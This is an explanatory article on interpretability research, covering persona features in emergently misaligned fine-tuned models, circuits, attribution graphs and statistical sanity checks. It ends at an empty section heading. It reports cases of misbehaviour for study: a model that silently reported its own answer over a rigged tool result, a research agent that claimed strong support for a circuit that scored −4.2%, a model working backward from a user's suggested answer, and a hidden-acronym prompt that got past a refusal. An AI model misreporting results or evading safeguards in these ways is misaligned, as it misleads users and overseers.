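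To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared the average strength of each feature before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 that had increased most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features, at a strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. Ten of the features strongly influenced misalignment.

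Wang and colleagues named the most powerful feature "toxic persona". It responded most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters and to "jailbreak" prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

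Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of characters. An unpleasant character is more likely to write insecure code or give bad advice, so strengthening that representation reduces the training penalty. Such a character also does many other unpleasant things, which is why the model becomes hostile in general. Further evidence comes from some of OpenAI's reasoning models, which referred to characters such as a "bad boy" in their chains of thought after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers.

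The toxic persona can't be the whole explanation. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. The models trained on insecure code differed most from the rest.

### Do misaligned models rely on these features?

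The ten features were the best of 1,000, which leaves open how many of the others would also have worked. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four smaller open-weight models. For each model, they chose about 30 features whose descriptions suggested misalignment, from a list of the features that fine-tuning had shifted most. For three of the models, they compared these with 50 random features from the same list. At the best strength that kept answers coherent, the random features produced misaligned answers in at most 0.2% of cases on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. Only about a fifth of the chosen features had a clear effect, though this is far more than expected by chance.

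Amplifying a Gemma 3 feature that responds to requests for an "evil" assistant raised the model's misalignment to 62%, whereas fine-tuning on bad examples had raised it to at most 35%. Because this intervention went well beyond what fine-tuning does, it shows how strongly the feature can affect the model, but not how much of the fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on the feature.

Vetter and colleagues also found that the features fine-tuning had strengthened most were not the most effective for steering. In two of the four models, the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned versions. Some features that fine-tuning had weakened worked well when the researchers strengthened them again. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for the role of an assistant cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. This shows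 that the feature can suppress misalignment, but not that its weakening originally caused it.

Nadaf tested necessity more directly, in a single model with 14 billion parameters. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read identical answers after two different instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences between the activations gave a "persona subspace" of a few directions. If V is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, removing the subspace from an activation means computing

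h ← h − V Vᵀ h

Removing the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. But when Nadaf removed it from a model that was already misaligned, misalignment fell by only 36%.

Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for misalignment to form but carries only about a third of its expression afterwards. The rest might pass through other parts of the model, as with redundant components, or removing the subspace might be less effective once training is over. The claim that the subspace is necessary is also uncertain, because the model without it also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The intervention may therefore have stopped the model from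 playing any bad character, rather than specifically stopping narrow training from spreading. The random subspace was also a weak control, because it probably carried much less of the model's normal activity.

Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The result from GPT-4o may not hold for smaller models.

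### Rival accounts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that doesn't require a general persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they argue that a model misbehaves most on prompts that resemble its training data. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of models and datasets.

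The form of the training data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. They then compared the directions that separate misaligned from aligned behaviour in different fine-tuned models. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from models trained on medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of about zero.

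They also tried removing these directions. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against a single direction that works for every misaligned model. The increase is harder to explain because the comparison didn't include a random direction.

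Finally, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil. The models' harmful answers showed no consistent relation to distance from the training data, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from switching on a general evil persona.

These findings rule out the simplest version of the persona account, but other versions could still be true. Distance predicts which prompts will get harmful answers, and the steering experiments test what in the model produces those answers. Fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly in contexts that resemble the training data, which would explain both sets of results. Researchers could test this by removing the persona features from a fine-tuned model and checking whether the relation to distance disappears.

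Vetter and colleagues also found that the format of the training text affects whether fine-tuning causes misalignment. They collected web pages, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated the persona features. Fine-tuning on this human-written text did not reliably cause misalignment. When another model rewrote the same content as questions and answers, up to 10.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. One interpretation they offer is that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the role of the assistant, and that text in an assistant's format does this more efficiently.

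*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about how easily the effect reverses. Wang and colleagues had found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to make a misaligned GPT-4o behave well again. Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and training on risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

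They reproduced emergent misalignment, but they could not consistently reproduce an internal sign of it. Other researchers had reported that the weights added by fine-tuning rotate suddenly when the behaviour changes. These results come from a different model and dataset, so they don't refute the recovery of GPT-4o. But repeating the GPT-4o experiment with answers of equal length would show whether secure code itself made the difference.

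## Assembling the parts into a step-by-step mechanism

Steering can show that a persona feature makes a model misbehave, but not what activates the feature or how it changes the words the model writes. To explain those steps, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks, an earlier design for processing sequences, as simple machines moving through a fixed list of states. Researchers have since explained a few tiny networks almost completely, but only parts of what happens in large models on some prompts.

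### A network that adds by turning dials

The best-understood case is a small transformer that learned modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest.

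The model soon got every training sum right, but it kept failing on the sums held out for testing until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them shot up to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden, late generalisation grokking.

The algorithm is easiest to picture as a dial with one hand. The hand turns *a*/113 of a full circle to represent the number *a*, then a further *b*/113 to add *b*. A full circle brings the hand back to the start, so its final position gives the sum modulo 113. The network uses several dials at once, and on a dial with frequency *k* the hand turns *k* times as far for each number.

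A hand's position has two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. The network looks these up for *a* and *b* when it reads the tokens. The attention heads and the MLP then combine them using a rule from school trigonometry, where *w* stands for 2πk/p and *p* is the modulus:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. Finally, the output weights compare the combined position with every possible answer *c* and add up the results from all the dials:

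score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For example, if p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7.

| Answer *c* | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

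A single dial gives the right answer the highest score, but the answers on either side of it score 0.62. If these scores were logits, softmax at a temperature of 1 would make the right answer only about 1.5 times as probable as either neighbour. With three dials, it would be 33 times as probable as any wrong answer, because each dial gives high scores to different wrong answers and these errors cancel out.

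With 113 numbers the neighbours are much closer together. On the slowest dial, an answer off by one scores 0.998. The trained network mainly used five faster dials, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

The first clue was the regular waves in the network's weights, since nobody had built cosines into it. More specific evidence came from the weights that turn the 512 MLP neurons into logits. These weights could span as many as 113 independent directions, but Nanda and colleagues found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the weights with an error below 0.55% of their size. Along these ten directions, the neurons' activations closely match the cosine and sine of w(a + b), as the algorithm requires.

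Ablation confirmed that the network uses these parts. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the predictions much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the researchers kept only the part of the MLP's output that lies along the ten directions, the network's loss halved. When they kept only the rest, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of 4.73 (ln 113) from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

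These tests are unusually strong because they cover every possible input, and because the proposed algorithm predicts which removals should hurt performance. The account is still imperfect, since the formula explains 95% of the variation in the logits and 79 of the 512 neurons don't fit a single frequency well. But removing everything outside the five frequencies from the logits cut the loss by 70%, so most of what the formula leaves out seems to be noise. The loss was already tiny, so this improvement made no practical difference to the answers.

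Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm in networks with other depths and other prime moduli. But Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that similar networks sometimes learn to average the positions of the two hands instead of adding their angles. The average lies on the line halfway between the hands, which is enough to work out the sum. If the hands point in nearly opposite directions, though, the average falls close to the centre of the dial and gives little information about the sum. The score of the right answer on each dial is therefore proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, whereas in the first algorithm it doesn't depend on the difference between *a* and *b*. Two networks can thus give the same answers by different methods, and a researcher can tell them apart by checking whether the right answer's logit varies with *a* − *b*.

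### A sudden jump with a gradual cause

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the circuit, they could trace how it formed. They took saved versions of the network from throughout training and measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training sums without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its performance hardly changed on either the training sums or the test sums, but removing the five frequencies did more and more damage because the circuit was forming. Performance on the test sums did not jump until passes 9,400 to 14,000, when the memorised material faded.

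Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a part of training that continually shrinks all the weights. Weight decay favours the circuit, which can do the sums with smaller weights than a memorised list needs. Varying the amount of weight decay supports this explanation. With less weight decay, the jump came much later, and without weight decay or a similar constraint, it never came. Enough training data also removed the delay.

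The two measurements couldn't have predicted the jump, since both rely on frequencies found in the finished network. Still, the case suggests that comparing versions of a model to find out when a behaviour began can mislead, because the behaviour may first appear long after the training that produced its mechanism.

### How to build an attribution graph

Nobody can read the weights of a large language model in this way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more modest method that explains one output token on one prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others and, eventually, the output.

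The method begins by replacing the model's MLP neurons with more readable parts. A sparse autoencoder wouldn't do, because it only rebuilds the activation it reads. Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, which reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can stand in for the computation. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from the residual stream *x* at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

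f_m = JumpReLU(W_enc,m x_m)

ŷ_n = Σ_{m ≤ n} W_dec,m→n f_m

Here f_m lists the strengths of the features at layer *m*, ŷ_n is the predicted MLP output at layer *n*, and JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Letting features skip layers shortens the explanation, because a concept repeated across many layers can become a single feature.

The replacement is imperfect. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller test model, the replacement had the same top token as the original on only half of the prompts. The researchers had limited these to prompts where the original was right but not very confident.

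To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back what the replacement model misses as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original model's run. These two changes guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way.

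Tracing is now simple arithmetic. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

contribution of s to t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose someone did this for the chess club's model and found that a feature for annotated games received 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a feature for lists of moves, 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6 from a feature for English questions, and 0.1 from an error node. These inputs add up to 0.7. They would then look for what activated the feature for lists of moves, and keep working back to the tokens of the message.

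Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs and rescales the contributions to each node so that they add up to 1. The list of moves would supply 1.2/1.9, or 63%, of the input to the annotated-game feature. If that feature supplied half of the input to the Russian token, the path through both would have a strength of 0.63 × 0.5, or 0.32. If A is the table of all rescaled contributions, the strengths of paths of every length add up to

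B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

and the software drops the nodes with the least total influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

A person then reads the remaining features and groups those that play the same role on this prompt. For example, a model that has to form an acronym may have three features for "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the person groups the three features into one "supernode".

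The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change the features in the original model by patching and steering, and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

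More general tests gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when researchers made the same change in the replacement and in the model, the difference between the two grew with every layer.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, the graph has two main parallel paths.

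One path approximates the sum. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Combining "near 92" with "ends in 5" gives 95.

The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries as an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature tried to detect every sum of 5 directly. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two cases add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the feature would also be active for at least one of these, and neither makes 5.

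Suppressing the features for the last digit 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the approximate one mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. This result strongly supports the graph, but suppressing the features for the 9 produced 91, while the same logic predicts 92, so the graph is clearly incomplete.

The model also uses this circuit outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so the year of publication ends in 5. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. Someone reading the citation would be unlikely to guess that the model was adding, which is probably the best argument for a method that doesn't begin with a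 hypothesis.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, which doesn't include the approximate path. But the graph for this conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to describe addition separately.

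Parallel paths appeared on almost every prompt. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the model used many of the same features to work out the meaning and other features to track the language. Swapping the early features that detect the language changed the language of the answer. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the later Jacobian lens experiment did not, perhaps because the layer, model or task differed. Someone investigating unwanted Russian replies could focus on the features that track the language, because the model would need the others in either language.

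### Why a model answers when it doesn't know

The same study found a mechanism behind some false answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it apologised and said it had no record of such a person.

The graphs suggest that the model declines by default, rather than after detecting that it lacks an answer. Whenever it is in a conversation with a user, features for being unable to answer are active unless something suppresses them. Recognising a famous name activates "known entity" features, which do suppress them. Batkin's name does not activate the "known entity" features, so the model apologises.

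When the researchers activated the "known" features on the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport. Suppressing them on the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The successful interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

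This part alone suggests how one kind of mistake happens. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, although it lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly, the model eventually declined to answer.

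The circuit explains why the model answered rather than declined. The choice of that particular paper has a more ordinary explanation, which is that a well-known paper in the right field is a plausible guess. The finding doesn't cover every invented answer, because a model may be confident for other reasons and these experiments tested only a few prompts on one model.

### The tool that returned 492

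Anthropic later combined attribution graphs with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate a more worrying output. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its software tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user posed an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked the model to run code to solve it. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions said that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that the model should report results accurately.

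This looks like either a lie about what the tool returned or a failure to use the result. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and went back to that answer. Deception appeared in them only at the token where the model gave the wrong result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

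An attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, before the tool had run. When the model wrote its answer, they outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's output. This agreement adds some support because the two methods work very differently. The graph is still only a hypothesis. The natural test would be to weaken the "91" features and see whether the model reports 492.

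The evidence about intent is weaker. The graph explains why the model wrote 491 rather than 492, but not why it didn't mention the difference, and that omission is what makes the output look dishonest. The earlier descriptions don't mention deception, but this doesn't rule it out, because NLAs leave out much of what an activation contains.

### What gets lost in a large model

These cases are the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even those graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is a subjective judgement by the people who developed the method. An investigator who has to explain one particular strange output can't choose an easier prompt, so they are more likely to fail than succeed.

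The explanations also differ in kind from that of the small network.

| | Network for modular addition | Attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All 12,769 sums | One output token on one prompt |
| Its parts | The network's own weights and neurons | Features of a replacement, plus error nodes |
| Attention | Included in the algorithm | Copied from the real run and left unexplained |
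| Main gap | 5% of the variation in the logits | A reconstruction error of 21.7%, before pruning |

The way the graph treats attention can hide the most interesting step. In one example, the model had to compute the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model can't compute that cosine, and the graph shows that it got its value of 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4. But the graph can't show why the model attended to the suggestion, which someone trying to stop this behaviour would need to know.

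Graphs also leave out features that should have been active but weren't. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. The model spelled out the word and began to give instructions before stopping itself. The graph showed that the model had assembled the word letter by letter, without first representing the whole word, but not why it failed to refuse once it had written the word. The researchers guessed that it had not yet connected the word with the request to make something. They found that activating a feature for making bombs at that point could make the model refuse immediately.

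Length is also a problem, because at 235 active features per token, a 1,000-token conversation has 235,000 feature activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe an attempt to reduce this number by training a sparse autoencoder on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. When a model wrongly said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, the usual features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But averaging discards the order of events, so these features are better for deciding where to look than for tracing a mechanism step by step.

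### Handing the work to machines

Reading and grouping the features of one graph takes a trained researcher an hour or two. In 2026 several research teams tried to automate this. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces neurons rather than transcoder features. For each neuron, the system measures which earlier tokens activated it and which output tokens it promoted, then groups neurons similar in both respects. Another model writes a description of each group. On the Dallas problem and others like it, these descriptions predicted what activates a group about as well as human-written ones did, and predicted the group's effects on the output better.

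Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler method. They give a language model a short description of every feature and ask it to group them, which costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. The system found the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing the features in these groups made the correct answer less likely.

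At that price, researchers can look for mechanisms without starting from a strange output. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had a model pick out ten for people to read. Two were interesting. In one, a small Gemma model was given text about a highway that "begins to follow the North" and continued it with "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the model kept writing, it named a fork of the Flathead River.

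Two out of 1,000 is a modest yield. On arithmetic, the method's labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure, so it would probably have missed the two paths behind 36 + 59. It also ignores where in the model and the prompt a feature is active, information a human reader would use.

Finding a circuit is also starting to take less work. Earlier automatic methods started from scratch for every behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that removes connections from a model while trying to preserve a given behaviour. The agent's skill carried over to behaviours it was not trained on.

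Explaining what a circuit does is harder to automate. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 84 small transformers built to follow known programs, so the agents' explanations could be checked against the right ones. The agents observed each component's activity, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal with an intervention. The best agents chose the right one of five general roles for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role, and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Their detailed descriptions of components scored only 0.59 out of 1 at best.

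The agents' first guesses were usually sensible. The agents more often went wrong when testing those guesses, because their plans were incomplete, their code was faulty or they left questions open. The agent based on GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models have since overtaken all those in the study, so at least the faulty code may be a temporary problem.

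Knowing whether an agent has discovered anything is also difficult. A popular test is to have it rediscover a published circuit, such as the 26 attention heads that the smallest GPT-2 uses to complete the sentence about John, Mary and the milk. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent seemed to match human experts on six such tasks, but it may have remembered the published results or guessed them. The experts' explanations were also sometimes incomplete. One proposed remedy, which requires no published answer, is to check whether components that an agent says do the same job can replace one another in the model.

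*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a research agent that set out to reproduce the circuit for John and Mary. The agent reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the published account, even though the circuit it had tested scored −4.2%.

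## Checking that the explanation is not an artefact of the method

The research agent that reported strong support for a circuit scoring −4.2% made a mistake that is obvious from the score. Mistakes are harder to spot when the scores are good, and some interpretability methods produce good scores even for networks that have learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time identified spots in the salmon's brain as predictors of the emotional situations. Some spots passed by chance because the analysis tested a great many without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent check for AI is to run a complete analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism in question,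 usually because its weights are random, and see whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this test on methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They compared a trained classifier's maps with those of an untrained copy and of a copy trained on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods did not depend on the weights or the training data. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network.

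Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia, a family of open language models, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. Another model described a sample of the SAEs' features, then used each description to judge which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

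The features themselves differed, though. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random copies most features at every depth responded to only one or a few. A feature for the token "Thursday" is easy to describe accurately, but it may reflect only the fact that "Thursday" was in the text, not anything the network had learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In some versions, they fixed the features' directions at random values or let them move only slightly during training. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used features to make targeted edits to the model, the restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.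 A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

Methods that intervene on the network can also produce artefacts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found circuits and matching algorithms in small random networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) matched random language models perfectly to an algorithm for the sentence about John and Mary.

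### Choosing what to compare with

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher runs the same method on the real network and on *B* randomised ones, then computes

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

This p-value is roughly the probability of such a good score if training had contributed nothing. If 2 of 100 random networks match the real one, *p* is 3/101, or about 0.03. With only 20 random networks, *p* can still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since it is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the real one.

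The test changes some familiar results. At every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, linear probes can use the activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

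The other layers can still carry information about nouns and verbs, because much of it is already in the tokens and random layers pass it on. An experiment on the geography of place names separates what the tokens contribute from what the trained layers add by randomising the layers of a Pythia model but keeping its trained token vectors. A probe on the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. With the trained layers it stayed slightly higher, and the difference was clear by the end of the model. The trained layers therefore add something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

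The right comparison depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to compare with | What an equally good score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Training produced this structure | The same architecture with all its weights random | The text and the architecture are enough to produce it |
| The layers compute this information | Trained token vectors followed by random layers | The information was already in the tokens |
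| This block of layers is responsible | The trained model with only that block randomised | The rest of the model is enough |
| These individual neurons are special | The same activations after a random rotation | Any other directions would do as well |
| The probe has found the concept | The same activations with shuffled labels | The probe can fit any labels |
| The structure supports this skill | A version from before the model learned the skill | The structure doesn't depend on the skill |

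A method can fail such a test on one task and pass it on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomisation test on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Two of the saliency methods now highlighted the right object, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, a good saliency map may look much like the output of an edge detector.

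### Scoring a circuit

Passing a random control shows that a method has detected something real, but not that its explanation is complete or correct. For circuits, researchers usually check three more properties.

A circuit is *faithful* if it behaves like the full model when everything outside it is ablated. Let F(M) be the full model's average score on a task, F(C) the score of the circuit alone, and F(∅) the score with everything removed. Then

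faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the score is the right answer's logit minus a wrong answer's, and it averages 4.0 for the full model, 3.5 for the circuit and 0 with everything removed. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.5 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.875.

That average can hide large errors. Suppose the full model scores 4 on every prompt, while the circuit scores 7 on half of them and 0 on the other half. The circuit's average is 3.5, so its faithfulness is still 0.875. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by taking the absolute gap between the two scores on each prompt before averaging. Here the gaps are 3 and 4, which average 3.5, whereas a circuit that scored 3.5 on every prompt would have an average gap of 0.5.

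Errors can also cancel within a single prompt if a circuit leaves out both helpful and harmful components. If most of the missing components are harmful, the faithfulness score can rise above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's.

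The score also depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices, including what to put in place of a removed activation and whether to cut whole components or only the connections between them. It compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same choices. Seemingly minor changes often changed the score a lot. A faithfulness of 0.875 therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the ablation method.

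*Completeness* asks whether the circuit still matches the model when both suffer the same damage. For every set of components K in the circuit, the gap

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small. This catches redundancy. If components A and B are redundant and the circuit contains only A, it is perfectly faithful. But without A, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, because it has B.

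The *minimality* test checks whether every component in the circuit is needed. Researchers can remove other components before testing a given one, because some components are redundant with each other. For example, if A and B can each produce the behaviour alone, removing only A changes nothing. Removing A after B has been removed destroys the behaviour, so A belongs in the circuit, and the same reasoning applies to B.

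*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original study of the John and Mary circuit, applied all three criteria. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, reproducing 87% of it. Every component made a difference of at least 1% in some condition. The circuit looked complete when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the gap between circuit and model rose as high as 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, which came within 0.1 of the full model, so faithfulness alone would have favoured it even though it was less complete.

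Shi and colleagues put six published circuits through three stricter tests. One test requires the circuit and the model to outscore each other about equally often, so even a circuit that scored 3.9 on every prompt where the model scored 4.0 would fail. Two circuits that researchers had written into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four found in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one, and two, including the John and Mary circuit, passed none. The discovered circuits were still much better than random parts of the model.

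### Testing a thousand components

Suppose a researcher ablates 1,000 components one at a time and keeps those whose effect passes the 5% threshold. If none of them matters, about 50 will pass anyway:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

If 60 pass, most are probably false positives. People are good at inventing a role for each one afterwards, which makes the list look more convincing than it is.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each component then needs a p-value of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005, or less, which keeps the chance of any false findings at 5% or less. If the p-values come from comparisons with B random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher would need at least 19,999 random networks.

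Testing the 60 candidates again on new prompts takes much less work. If 50 of them passed by luck, only two or three of those should pass again. The new prompts have to differ from the ones used to select the candidates, because candidates that passed by luck would pass on the same prompts again.

The count of tests should include every analysis the researcher tried. Someone who tests 12 layers with three kinds of ablation and two output measures has run 72 analyses before choosing the best one to report.

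### Matching a network to an algorithm

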